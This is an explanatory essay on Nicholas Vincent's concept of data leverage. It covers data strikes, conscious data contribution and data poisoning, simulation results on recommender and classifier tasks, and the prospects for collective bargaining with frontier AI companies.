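# Nicholas Vincent on data leverage, data strikes and data dividends

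## What is data leverage, and how can people use it?

Data leverage is the influence people have over an organization because its technology depends on data they produce. A search engine learns to rank pages from users' clicks, an online shop bases its recommendations on past purchases and ratings, and a chatbot learns from text that millions of people wrote for other reasons. People can use this dependence to bargain, because if enough of them stopped supplying data, or supplied it to a rival, the organization's technology would get worse or the rival's would get better.

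The term "data leverage" comes from Nicholas Vincent and his co-authors. Vincent is a computer scientist who studies how data made by people gives AI systems their value. Simon Fraser University's page *Nicholas Vincent* lists him as an assistant professor of computing science with a 2022 doctorate from Northwestern University, where Brent Hecht advised him. He writes a newsletter called *Data Leverage*.

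### Data as labor

Vincent built on the work of economists and technologists who wanted people to earn something from their data. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued that companies treat the traces people leave online as capital, a by-product of free services that belongs to whoever collects it. They proposed treating data as labor instead, with the rewards going to the people who produce it. They argued that this labor earns roughly nothing because firms like Google and Facebook are monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can set the price. As a result, they said, profits go to firms that employ few people for their size, and those firms get worse data because nobody pays people with expertise to supply it.

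Posner and Weyl, a law professor and an economist, point out in their book *Radical Markets* that a single person's threat to withdraw her data from Facebook isn't credible. They propose a data labor union, which would recruit members by promising them higher payments and, once it had enough of them, threaten Facebook or Google with a strike. In the more elaborate version, members reach their accounts through the union's own platform, so the union can block access during a strike and nobody can secretly break it. The union would also certify the quality of members' data and help them develop their skills. Posner and Weyl concede that the union might abuse its authority, but think the benefits outweigh that risk while no market for data labor exists.

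Tang, one of the people behind an early attempt at a data labor union in the Netherlands, told Netkwesties in *Collective representation with first data labor union* that he hoped for millions of members. He added that the union wouldn't have to be really big to negotiate with Facebook and Google.

Most people wouldn't call scrolling work. *Is Data Labor?* raises the objection that work, in the everyday sense, involves effort and importance, and that handing over data mostly lacks both. The paper also partly defends the idea that data is labor, arguing that labor law exists to protect people from the dangers of bargaining in a weak position and that users face similar dangers. Vincent and the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim make the fairly modest claim that clicks and scrolls are a "thin form of labor", according to Miller in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers,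 Not Byproducts*. The label matters less for leverage than for wages, because a company that needs people's data is vulnerable to losing it whether or not anyone deserves payment.

### How it differs from a boycott or a vote

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) turned these ideas into a general framework. It defines data leverage as the power people have because computing technologies depend on human-generated data. A group exerts it by taking, or threatening to take, data-related actions that harm an organization's technology or help its competitors' technology. The specific types of action are called data levers. A group might demand payment, better privacy, different content moderation, or an end to a harmful algorithm.

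A data strike overlaps with a consumer boycott, but Vincent's dissertation, also titled *Data Leverage* (2022), distinguishes the two. Boycotters are consumers who withhold money or patronage, while strikers are laborers who withhold work. Someone who quits YouTube does both, because the site loses a viewer and the record of what that viewer watches and likes. Someone who keeps buying from an online shop but browses in private windows and never rates anything is striking without boycotting.

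Vincent uses a pizza chain to explain how a data strike differs from an ordinary boycott. In an ordinary boycott, the pizza tastes the same to everyone who keeps eating it. If the boycott worked like a data strike, it would make the pizza worse for the remaining customers, which might drive some of them away. It would also let people who can't afford better pizza act against the cheap local chain while still eating there.

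Real events are harder to classify. In January 2021, millions of people left WhatsApp for Signal and Telegram after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company, and Facebook delayed the change. MIT Technology Review, in *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you*, described this as a possible case of data leverage. It could just as well be ordinary consumer pressure, since Facebook stood to lose users as well as their data. Vincent told the magazine that only the company really knows how much a campaign has affected its systems, which makes the theory hard to test from outside.

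Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) describes data leverage as a "third avenue" that complements consumer pressure and the political process. A user can turn on a tracking blocker today, without waiting for an election, then for legislators to pass a rule and someone to enforce it. But some of the strongest uses of data leverage still depend on politics, because they need laws that let people delete their data or move it.

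### The three levers

In a data strike, people withhold or delete data so that an organization has less of it to train or run its systems. Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech?* gives the example of a group of people who install tracking blockers so that companies can't use their browsing history to recommend products.

Conscious data contribution means giving data to an organization one supports, to help it compete with a company one wants to pressure. People might download their browsing history and give it to a start-up, or switch search engines for that purpose. It doesn't require anyone to stop using the original company's service. The idea comes from Vincent and Hecht's *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*

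Data poisoning means deliberately supplying misleading data so that a system trained on it performs worse. A listener who misleads a music service about their taste is doing this on a very small scale.

A withholding strike, one of two forms of data strike, stops the flow of new data. It needs almost no legal support, and it suits cases where the company has no stored data to fall back on, such as reviews of a new television show or the location data used to predict traffic. It does not affect data the company already holds, which people often overlook. Vincent and colleagues cite research finding that only a minority of users who deleted the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or remove their personal data.

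In a deletion strike, people use rights under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation or the California Consumer Privacy Act to have that older data erased. But a trained model can work without the original records, because training has already adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the data. A company could erase every photo a striker ever uploaded, and its image classifier would perform exactly as before because the weights would still carry what training extracted from those photos. Vincent and colleagues call this "data laundering". For the deletion to affect the model, the company has to retrain it without the deleted data or get rid of it.

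There is some precedent for forcing a company to do that. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. But the order applied only to that company, and it doesn't give users a general right to demand the same.

### Why small strikes fail and small gifts can work

Even if the company does retrain, it may hardly notice the missing data, because training data has diminishing returns. Each additional piece improves a model less than the one before, so a learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the amount of training data, rises steeply at first and then flattens.

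Here is an invented example. Suppose a model's error rate is 5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people whose data the company has.

| People in the training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 15.1% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 500,000 | 0.71% |
| 999,000 | 0.50025% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

If a thousand people strike against a company with a million users, and the company deletes their data and retrains, its error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.50025%, a change nobody would detect. If the same thousand people give their data to a start-up with only a hundred users, the start-up's error rate falls from 50% to about 15%. The value of one more person on this curve is proportional to *n* to the power of −3/2, so a new contributor is worth a million times more to the start-up than to the incumbent.

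Real curves differ by task and don't follow this formula, but the asymmetry is the framework's main strategic idea. Vincent and colleagues conclude that a small strike against a company with plenty of data undoes only its last, nearly worthless gains, whereas a small group can greatly improve a competitor that has little data. In the simulations they draw on, about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of its best possible performance.

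Tang's hope that a union could get a seat at the table without great numbers would look misplaced if its bargaining power came only from the damage it could do to a model. In the invented example, even a strike by half of all users leaves the company with an error rate of 0.71%. A small union would have to rely on publicity, or on members whose data is unusually valuable. Vincent and colleagues discuss the second option, in which organizers could recruit heavy users or focus on one genre of film so that only recommendations for that genre fail.

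Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues doubted that returns fall off so fast. They accepted that the value of data drops steeply for any fixed estimate, but argued that more data also lets companies take on harder tasks, which may be worth more. Returns might then decline only gradually, or even increase. That would help strikers, since large companies would still want more data, but it would make conscious data contribution less effective. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues note that some of these harder tasks can't be started without ample data, and a start-up with a thousand donors would get little value from their data.

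### How the levers compare

Vincent and colleagues rate each lever on three axes. They base the ratings on their own judgment of existing research and call them an initial assessment.

| Lever | Barriers to entry | Legal and ethical problems | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate: non-use is hard, and strikers get a worse service | Lower: but deletion needs privacy laws | Moderate: small groups do little, large groups can do a lot |
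| Data poisoning | Higher: takes time, effort and sometimes expertise | Higher: deceptive and potentially illegal | Moderate: small groups can do a lot, but companies build defenses |
| Conscious data contribution | Lower: people keep their existing services | Moderate: can expose other people's data or improve a harmful technology | Moderate: small groups can do a lot, later contributors add less |

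All three levers are rated "moderate" for impact, but they work differently. A strike achieves nothing until many people join. With conscious data contribution, the first contributions improve a competitor's model the most, but a better model may not be enough for a start-up that lacks capital or whose potential customers find switching a nuisance. If the start-up can't compete, the incumbent has no reason to change. Helping a competitor also doesn't solve the problem if the technology is harmful whoever runs it, as critics say of some uses of facial recognition.

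Poisoning is the most problematic of the three because it works by deception and can hurt other users of the same service. The damage could be serious if the system supports medical decisions, blocks hate speech or makes technology accessible to disabled people. Its legality is unsettled. Vincent and colleagues mention that laws on computer abuse and fraud, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may apply in some cases, and that whether people see poisoning as dissent or sabotage will depend on the society and the details of the case. In his *Short Guide*, Vincent still calls it ethically and legally complicated and leaves it out of his advice, though he thinks some forms are lawful, even if they may breach a service's terms.

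Data poisoning is also hard to sustain, because companies have a strong incentive to detect bad data and poisoners must keep finding new ways to avoid detection. If a company finds and removes their data, the effect is no greater than that of a data strike. Vincent and colleagues expect both poisoning and strikes on shared resources such as Wikipedia to do substantially more harm than good, because they would hurt readers everywhere and organizations that nobody meant to target.

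The framework looks weakest on barriers to entry, which can deter even people who are willing to take part. People who try to give up a platform often describe it in terms of addiction, such as "withdrawal" and "relapsing". In 2019 the reporter Kashmir Hill tried to cut five technology giants out of her life. According to MIT Technology Review, she spent six miserable weeks struggling with basic digital tasks, with no noticeable effect on the companies. A data strike requires less, since an Amazon customer can keep shopping and just stop writing reviews. But a recommender system can't personalize anything for strikers it has no data on, so they nearly always suffer the largest drop in quality.

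That is a classic collective action problem, because each striker loses something right away but benefits only if many others join. In one survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's products in protest, and 30% were already doing so. Getting them to act together and keep going is harder. Ali Alkhatib, a researcher at the University of San Francisco who welcomed the framework, asked how people who use a search engine for five seconds could come to see themselves as a lasting community.

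Access to the levers is unequal too. Poisoning takes spare time and bandwidth, and the people best able to do it are machine learning researchers and other technologists, whom Vincent and colleagues describe as already relatively privileged. Data caps can prevent people from uploading large amounts of data to a competitor. Hate groups can also use data leverage. They already exploit gaps in search results to spread their material, and Vincent and colleagues see no clear-cut way to stop them from using other forms of data leverage.

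## How well do data strikes and data contribution work in simulations?

Outsiders can't see how much a data strike damages a company's systems, so Vincent and his co-authors ran simulations. They took public datasets, removed some of the data, retrained a model on the rest and measured how much worse it performed. They published a study of data strikes using this method in 2019 and one of conscious data contribution in 2021.

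### What a strike does to a recommender

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used ratings from MovieLens, a website where people rate films from one to five stars and get recommendations in return. Their main dataset has a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They trained a standard recommender on it using singular value decomposition, which finds patterns of taste in the ratings and uses them to predict how someone would rate a film.

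The simulated strikers delete their accounts but keep using the service as guests. The recommender has no data on them, so it ranks films for them by average rating. Boycotters also delete their data, but they stop using the service. Everyone else gets recommendations from a model trained without the deleted data.

The researchers invented a measure called surfaced hits to compare the two tactics. A hit is a film that a user rated four stars or higher. The researchers hide a fifth of the ratings from the model and have it rank each user's hidden films. Suppose six of a user's ten hidden films are hits. If the model ranks five of those hits in its top six, it has surfaced five of the six. The score is the share of all users' hits that the model surfaces. A boycotter's hits stay in the total but all count as missed, because the company can no longer recommend anything to that person.

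With all the data, the model surfaces 77.4% of hits. If a random 30% of users boycott, the figure falls to 53.9%, but if they strike instead, it falls only to 76.7%.

Nearly all of the boycott's effect comes from users leaving. Losing 30% of them would lower the figure from 77.4% to about 54.2% even if recommendations for everyone else stayed just as good. The loss of their data lowers it by only another 0.3 points.

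The strike's 0.7-point drop cancels half of the improvement from personalization (50.2%, before rounding). Ranking films by average rating, with no personalization, already finds about 76% of hits, and personalization adds only 1.4 points. A strike by 37.5% of users would bring the recommender down to the level of an algorithm introduced in 1999.

In the simulation, such a strike halved the recommender's advantage over showing everyone the same list, but the recommender still found 99% as many hits as before. Quartz overstated this result when it reported that Netflix's algorithm would lose "half its predictive power".

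### Is personalization the right yardstick?

The argument for measuring strikes this way is that a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Vincent and colleagues cite the example of Netflix. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) estimated in *The Netflix Recommender System* that personalization and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations.

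However, the 1.4-point gap is partly due to the test's design. The model only has to rank films that the user chose to watch and rate, and MovieLens users like most of what they rate, so even a random order finds roughly 62% of hits. A real service has to pick a few titles from thousands, which is much harder without knowing the user, so personalization may matter more there than in the simulation.

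Netflix's own data gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modeled the choices of two million users. They estimated that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce the chance that someone watches anything on a given day by 12%. If a strike removed a third to a half of the benefit of personalization, that chance would fall by about 4% to 6%. This conversion is rough because nobody knows whether losses in a MovieLens simulation translate directly into lost viewing. The result is several times the loss estimated from the raw hits, but far below the roughly 30% that Netflix would lose if the same people left.

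Personalization can be worth much more to a shop. In an experiment on the Chinese retailer Alibaba, described in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, researchers stopped using personal data in home page recommendations to 555,800 randomly chosen customers. Clicks and sales fell sharply, and Harvard Business Review (2024) put the drop in purchases at 81%. These customers were in much the same position as data strikers who keep shopping. So losing half the benefit of personalization could do far more damage to some companies than to others.

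MovieLens is also an odd stand-in for either business. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, found that nearly half of the users they studied had entered all their ratings in a single day. These users were mostly rating films they had already seen, which is different from choosing what to watch or buy. Fan and colleagues warn that algorithms that do well on MovieLens may not do well elsewhere. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had a similar problem at Netflix, where tests on past data didn't predict the results of live experiments as well as they wanted.

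### Why size protects the company

Vincent and colleagues repeated the simulation on a MovieLens dataset with 20 times as many ratings. A 30% strike now involved 41,400 people instead of about 1,800, but it did less damage relative to the benefit of personalization.

| Effect of a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalization, in points of surfaced hits | 1.4 | 3.3 |
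| Share of that benefit lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Share of that benefit lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The likely reason is that many people in a large dataset have similar tastes, so the remaining users' ratings still contain most of the patterns in the strikers' ratings. On the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike to hurt non-strikers as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller one.

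Here too, the comparison depends on the measure. Personalization adds more surfaced hits on the larger dataset, so losing 37.0% of that gain lowers surfaced hits by about 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 on the smaller one. Non-strikers, however, lose less on the larger dataset by either measure, about 0.14 points compared with 0.36.

Most of the remaining loss comes from strikers no longer getting personalized results. If 30% of users give up personalization entirely, roughly 30% of its total benefit disappears, however much data the company has. That accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points lost on the smaller dataset and about 30 of the 37 on the larger one. Vincent and colleagues see this as a source of power even over companies with a lot of data, because a company can't work out what a particular striker likes from any amount of other people's data.

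I think this is right as far as it goes, but it's a weaker kind of power.

A Netflix subscriber who joins a data strike still pays the full subscription, so the company loses no revenue until worse recommendations make that person cancel. A retailer would lose revenue sooner, through lost sales.

Real companies are also far larger than either dataset. When Quartz covered the study, 30% of Netflix's users was about 55 million people. Netflix now has 325 million subscribers, according to Quartz, so 30% would be nearly 100 million. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern continues, the other 70% of users would probably notice no difference.

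### Strikes by like-minded groups

A group whose tastes differ from everyone else's can also hold its own strike. Vincent and colleagues simulated strikes by half the members of a group, such as women or horror fans, and compared the effect on the other half with the effect on everyone outside the group.

| Half of this group strikes | Change in hits for the rest of the group | Change in hits for everyone else | Ratio |
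|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% | 1.1 |
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% | 4.2 |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% | 7.2 |
| Under-18s | −0.27% | −0.03% | 9.0 |

When half of the under-18s strike, the other under-18s lose nine times as much as older users do. That ratio measures how concentrated the damage is, not how large. A strike by men does more harm to both groups in absolute terms, because men supplied about three quarters of the ratings.

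Vincent and colleagues suggest that the damage from a strike stays within the striking group when its members have unusual viewing habits, since nobody else's data can replace theirs. The evidence for this is mixed. Across groups, the correlation between how unusual the habits are and how much the damage stays within the group is 0.55, but a few extreme groups seem to account for it. When the researchers compared rankings, which reduces the effect of outliers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. When artists went on strike, recommendations for other artists even improved slightly.

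Concentrated damage could help organizers. Horror fans who get poor recommendations might move to a rival site, which gives the company a reason to negotiate even if its average performance barely changes. But the damage falls most heavily on the people most like the strikers. Vincent and colleagues note that women might refuse to join a women's strike against a service that other women depend on. They also worry that companies could run the same simulations to find out which groups they can safely ignore.

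### Giving the data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht simulated conscious data contribution with two imaginary companies. Large Co. starts with a full dataset and Small Co. starts with almost no data. Some of Large Co.'s users then give Small Co. a copy of their data, and in some versions they also delete their data from Large Co.

The companies compete on four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which images Pinterest users will interact with, sorting pictures into ten classes, and detecting toxic comments. The picture and comment datasets don't record who produced each item, so for those tasks the researchers sampled items instead of people, and "20% of users" means 20% of the data.

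Each task has its own measure of performance, so Vincent and Hecht created a common score, Data Leverage Power. When people contribute data, with or without a strike, the formula is:

Data Leverage Power = (small − baseline) / (large − baseline)

Here "small" and "large" are the two companies' performance, and "baseline" is the performance of a system with very little data. A score of 0 means that Small Co. performs no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 means that it performs as well as Large Co.

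In Vincent and Hecht's example, the baseline accuracy is 0.5 and Large Co. starts at 1.0. Ten percent of users contribute their data to Small Co., which brings its accuracy to 0.7. The score is Small Co.'s improvement over the baseline divided by Large Co.'s, or 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the contributors also delete their data from Large Co. and its accuracy drops to 0.9, the score rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, even though Small Co.'s accuracy hasn't changed.

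The first formula would always give zero for a strike on its own, because Small Co. gains nothing. For that case, the score measures how far Large Co. has fallen from its best performance toward the baseline:

Data Leverage Power = (large − best) / (baseline − best)

With the same numbers, a strike alone would score (0.9 − 1.0) / (0.5 − 1.0) = 0.2. Comparing the two formulas' results assumes that hurting Large Co. and helping Small Co. achieve the same thing. Vincent and Hecht state this assumption, but a company might react very differently to a worse product than to a better rival.

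The main result is that contributions from 20% of users bring Small Co. at least 80% of the way to Large Co.'s best performance on every task.

| Task | Participation for a score of 0.5 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Picture classes | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Deleting the data as well adds little. At 30% participation, it raises the score by at most 0.05.

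Whether 80% of the way is good enough depends on the task. With 20% of the data, Small Co. still misclassified about one picture in six. Its film predictions matched the best published results of 2008, which many viewers might accept. The score also depends on the baseline. The toxic comment detector already scored about 0.9 out of 1 on its usual measure with 1% of the data, so the competitor had only a small gap to close. But Vincent and Hecht didn't tune the models for small datasets, so a real start-up might get more out of the same contributions.

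The 80% figure comes from testing each company on its own users, so Small Co. only has to serve the people who contributed. Vincent and Hecht also tested both companies on a fixed set of data that neither could train on. The results for pictures and comments were almost the same, because whether a comment is toxic doesn't depend on who wrote it. For the two recommenders, the steep early gains disappeared and performance rose in a straight line with participation. Small Co. would then get only about a fifth of the possible improvement from 20% of users.

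Contributors have the strikers' problem in reverse, because they mostly improve the service for themselves and for newcomers who bring their own data. A start-up could ask new customers to upload their viewing history when they join, but it couldn't give them good recommendations until they did.

The percentages are also hard to apply to very large companies. Twenty percent of the users in the film dataset is about 14,000 people, while 20% of Netflix's subscribers is 65 million. A model's performance depends on how much data it has, not on what share of a rival's data that is, so a competitor might need data from far fewer than 20% of Netflix's subscribers, but the simulations don't show how many fewer.

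### What the simulations leave out

Neither study models whether a company would give in, which would depend on what the strikers demand as well as how much damage they can do. A company might change a privacy setting to avoid losing 5% of its engagement, but it wouldn't hand over a large share of its profits.

The simulations also don't model how strikers would be recruited. Vincent and colleagues call a 30% strike realistic because surveys in Europe and the US found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But those people acted for many different causes and against many different companies. Vincent and Hecht acknowledged to Quartz that organizing millions of people would be a challenge, though Vincent has since argued that taking part is getting easier.

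Later research has mostly left this gap open. The work has grown into a field now called algorithmic collective action, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the field's known difficulties. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies users who coordinate their ratings to promote neglected content, and in one experiment it assumes that 80% of the fans of popular books take part.

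The simulated companies also don't respond to users' actions. Vincent and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they don't count users who quit over bad recommendations, but that would hold only if the company did nothing. A real company could buy replacement data or improve its algorithm. In a 2025 experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen recommender with one that Netflix kept updating for 60 days. The updated version increased viewing, mainly by recommending moderately popular titles more often. The researchers attribute this to better algorithms' ability to work out people's tastes from less data. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that data and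 algorithms reinforce each other at small scale but can replace each other once a company has a lot of either.

Strikers may also find it hard to withhold their data. Simulated strikers browse as guests, which Netflix subscribers can't do because they have to log in. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that by 2015 the company relied less on star ratings than on records of what each member watched, when and on which device. Someone who stops rating films but keeps watching them still supplies most of the data the recommender uses.

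The biggest omissions from the simulations of conscious data contribution are capital and switching costs. Vincent and Hecht chose models that were cheap to train, partly because they had to train 70 of them for each task. They warned that small competitors might be unable to afford models costing up to $245,000 to train, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, might be too expensive ever to study this way. Both studies predate the spread of chatbots built on such models, so their evidence about AI systems is dated, and whether their results apply to frontier models is a separate question.

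## Can the public still bargain with frontier AI companies, and under what rules?

A frontier AI company trains its largest models on so much text that it would never notice one person's refusal to contribute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Verge in 2024 that creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content" (Robertson, *Mark Zuckerberg*, 2024). He said Meta would stop using their work if they objected, and he didn't expect that to change the outcome much. Meta later argued that one book was worth 0.06% on a benchmark, "no different from noise", as Vincent noted in *Long Posts*, the index of his essays.

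Vincent agreed with much of this in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value...?* (2024). One way to value a person's data is to train a model with and without it, then compare the results. For most people and small organizations, he wrote, the difference is nearly zero. But he objected that Zuckerberg assumed creators would never coordinate.

Coordination matters because people's data overlaps, which can make a group's data worth much more than the sum of its members' individual values. On the invented learning curve from the first section, a million people's data gives an error rate of 0.5%. Removing any one person raises the error rate by 0.00000025 percentage points, and 990,000 such increases add up to about 0.25 points. If those 990,000 people left together, the error rate would rise by 4.5 points, 18 times as much.

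Vincent concedes in his *Short Guide* of March 2026 that it is harder than ever to seriously harm a model's general capabilities through collective action. He also expects AI companies to rely more on licensed data, private collections and synthetic data, which AI models generate. He thinks this shifts leverage toward scarce data rather than ending it.

OpenAI's licensing deals with News Corp and Stack Overflow give Vincent some support, because they show that large data collections have a price. But the sellers are companies, and a deal with a website doesn't give its users any say.

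A company may also take the data without paying. Barrientos reports in *Zuckerberg Allegedly Personally Ordered the Scraping of Copyrighted Material To Train AI* (2026) that five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that Zuckerberg dropped a $200 million licensing budget and authorized the company to pirate 267 terabytes of books and articles. If the allegations are true, Meta thought these works were together worth a lot of money, but the publishers couldn't bargain because they had no way to withhold them.

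### Can experts withhold their judgment?

Vincent argues that as companies sell general-purpose models to more professions, they depend on more small groups of experts who hold useful data and can judge the results. One of the many millions of people who contribute to a model's general abilities might also be one of only ten experts on a particular task.

Vincent is most optimistic about evaluation data, meaning the tests, expert judgments and feedback that developers use to measure how good an AI system is. In *Evaluation Data Leverage* (2025), he called it the most "stable" source of leverage, because leverage from training data depends on unsettled law and on whether people can block scraping.

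His example was Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He wrote that evaluators would have to compare its reports with ones that experts wrote to find out whether it does hours of expert work in minutes. He assumed that an expert costs $200 an hour and takes five hours to write a report. Paying experts for 700,000 reports, one for every ten articles on English Wikipedia, would then cost $700 million. Having two experts work on each report would double the cost, and properly measuring how much experts disagree could raise it to tens of billions.

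A company could spend far less than Vincent's $700 million. For $2.5 million, it could pay for a random sample of 2,500 reports and estimate the agent's overall pass rate to within about two percentage points. The $700 million would pay for a sample of that size in each of 280 fields. So the cost is large only if buyers want reliable results for every specialty, which they might in medicine but probably not for a tool that summarizes news.

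Vincent also claims that workers in a field could easily make it practically impossible to measure how well AI performs there, which seems too strong. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it advertised that 260 physicians with experience in 60 countries had given feedback on the model's outputs more than 600,000 times. This shows that OpenAI values expert judgment highly, but also that it needs few doctors and can recruit them from many countries. A strike would fail if a few hundred qualified people anywhere were willing to do the work.

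Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale already recruit experts for AI labs. In *The AI "Evaluation Crisis" Is an Opportunity to Get Data Flow Right*, Vincent (2026) argues that the need for fresh, trustworthy evaluations is forcing labs to build the relationships they skipped when they scraped the web, with the people behind their data. Those people could end up as isolated gig workers or as members of guilds that set standards and bargain for them. He accepts that labs need fewer human judges in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers, but expects labs will still need experts in most other fields.

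Vincent thinks organized professions such as medicine and law have the best chance of bargaining. Most office workers have no union and no rights over what they write for their employer, and a large firm can test an AI agent against records of its own employees' work. Workers also have to know that their work will be used to evaluate AI, because nothing about a document marks it as test data or training data. Vincent adds that this kind of leverage peaks just after a company releases a new kind of product that nobody has tested properly.

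A strike by evaluators could also make AI less safe. If doctors refuse to test a medical chatbot, its developer may release it with less testing. The refusal gives the doctors power only if regulators, hospitals or customers won't accept an untested product.

### Switching products and the QuitGPT boycott

Vincent's practical advice in the *Short Guide* is for most people, who aren't one of ten experts on anything. He recommends that they opt out of having their chats used for AI training unless the company offers something in return, such as direct benefits or much more openness about how it uses the data. He also suggests exporting chat histories, rotating between AI products, and using services that give access to several companies' models. People who want to limit how much data they give away could use a web interface instead of a coding agent, because an agent may expose files on their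 computer.

His reason is that these steps take little effort and make it easier to act later. People who leave a social network leave their friends behind, but chatbot users can usually export their history as text and continue elsewhere. If a company tries to lock users in with a proprietary memory feature, a capable AI agent may be able to extract the important parts for them. Vincent warns that switching could become hard again if chatbots become part of social networks, as xAI is trying to do with Grok on X.

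Easy switching helps companies too, because a customer who left in protest can come back just as easily. Vincent also suggests that people could publish less on the open internet, or use more restrictive licenses, until the rules on scraping are clearer. That would protect their bargaining position but leave less for other readers to use.

Vincent wrote the guide during QuitGPT, a grassroots boycott of OpenAI in early 2026, when the public was reacting to OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with US government bodies. Its organizers claimed 1.5 million participants. Vincent noted that use of Anthropic's Claude seemed to be surging, but he called the available signals noisy. He didn't endorse a campaign for or against any company.

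The boycott was still going in June 2026, when a youth-led movement was urging people to delete ChatGPT (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). That month the organizers said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel (Everything-PR, 2026, *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations*). This is lower than the earlier count of participants, but pledges and participants may not be comparable, so support hadn't necessarily fallen. Neither number measures how many people actually left, so the boycott's effect on OpenAI is unknown.

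QuitGPT is also weak evidence for data leverage in particular, because OpenAI is far more likely to notice lost revenue than lost data. If someone moves to Claude and follows Vincent's advice to opt out of training, Anthropic gains a customer but no training data. Still, the habit of switching could make a future data campaign easier.

### The case for collective bargaining

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and other information producers negotiate with AI companies in groups. The argument starts with an old problem in economics. Competition pushes the price of a good toward the cost of producing one more copy, which for an article is almost nothing. The first copy may have taken months of work, so its author can't recover the cost unless something limits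 copying.

Societies have dealt with this through copyright and patents, secrecy, public funding and private monopolies. It also helped that information was hard to use. A rival might have a company's published research but lack the expertise to turn it into a product. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI removes much of this difficulty and can also extract the facts and ideas in a work, which copyright doesn't protect. The information then becomes more useful to everyone else while its producer earns less from it. They fear that people will stop producing information or keep it secret, eventually causing an "ecological collapse" of shared information.

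They expect the profits to go to whoever has the most capital. If everyone can analyze the same public information, those with more money to act on it have the advantage, and they can use their profits to increase it. In the extreme case, a "capital singularity", a few actors or even one would control most capital and information.

They also consider this a safety problem, because they expect the race for dominance to favor companies that set safety and public accountability aside. They add that auditors need private information to test powerful AI, since a test reveals little if the system has already seen the answers. If AI companies controlled all the valuable information, independent auditors would have nothing left to test them with. Vincent has separately suggested that a billionaire interested in AI safety should fund organizing by data workers.

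The claim that capital will concentrate is the most speculative part of the argument. Cheap access to information could also help small companies, especially if they can copy the abilities of leading models by training on those models' outputs (distillation). Vincent raises this possibility himself in *Almost Everybody — Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies — Stands to Benefit* (2025). He thinks a free-for-all would do more harm than good because the public would lose its bargaining power, but neither work includes an estimate of how the two effects compare.

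Vincent and colleagues want producers to form data coalitions, groups that pool their members' data so that a company gets all of it or none. A coalition could negotiate over payment, reporting requirements and what companies may use the data for. Its members would also have to stop companies from bypassing the negotiation, because a company that can scrape the same articles elsewhere has no reason to make a deal. Vincent and colleagues prefer this to relying on regulation alone, since AI companies have political influence and national rules are hard to coordinate. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because people would still need capital to profit from them.

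### What could break a coalition

Competition law may be the first obstacle. Employees can generally bargain together under labor law, but independent writers or newspapers that agree on a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission for a "safe harbor", a rule confirming that coalitions of information producers don't break antitrust law. They suggest US states might also help, under a doctrine that exempts some state-authorized conduct from federal antitrust law. They admit in a footnote that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions.

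Free-riding also gets only a footnote, although it may be harder to solve. A writer who stays out of a coalition can still benefit from any general rules it wins, without paying dues or turning down offers. As a coalition raises the price of its data, an outsider can gain more by undercutting it.

Some outsiders will undercut a coalition without meaning to, which Vincent calls "accidental scabbing". He imagines a group of writers negotiating with an AI company when researchers release a large set of textbooks on the same subjects under an open license. The company trains on the textbooks, and the price of the writers' data falls to zero. A legal safe harbor would not prevent this. Coalitions therefore look most promising for data that outsiders can't easily replace, such as a steady supply of new reporting or expert judgments.

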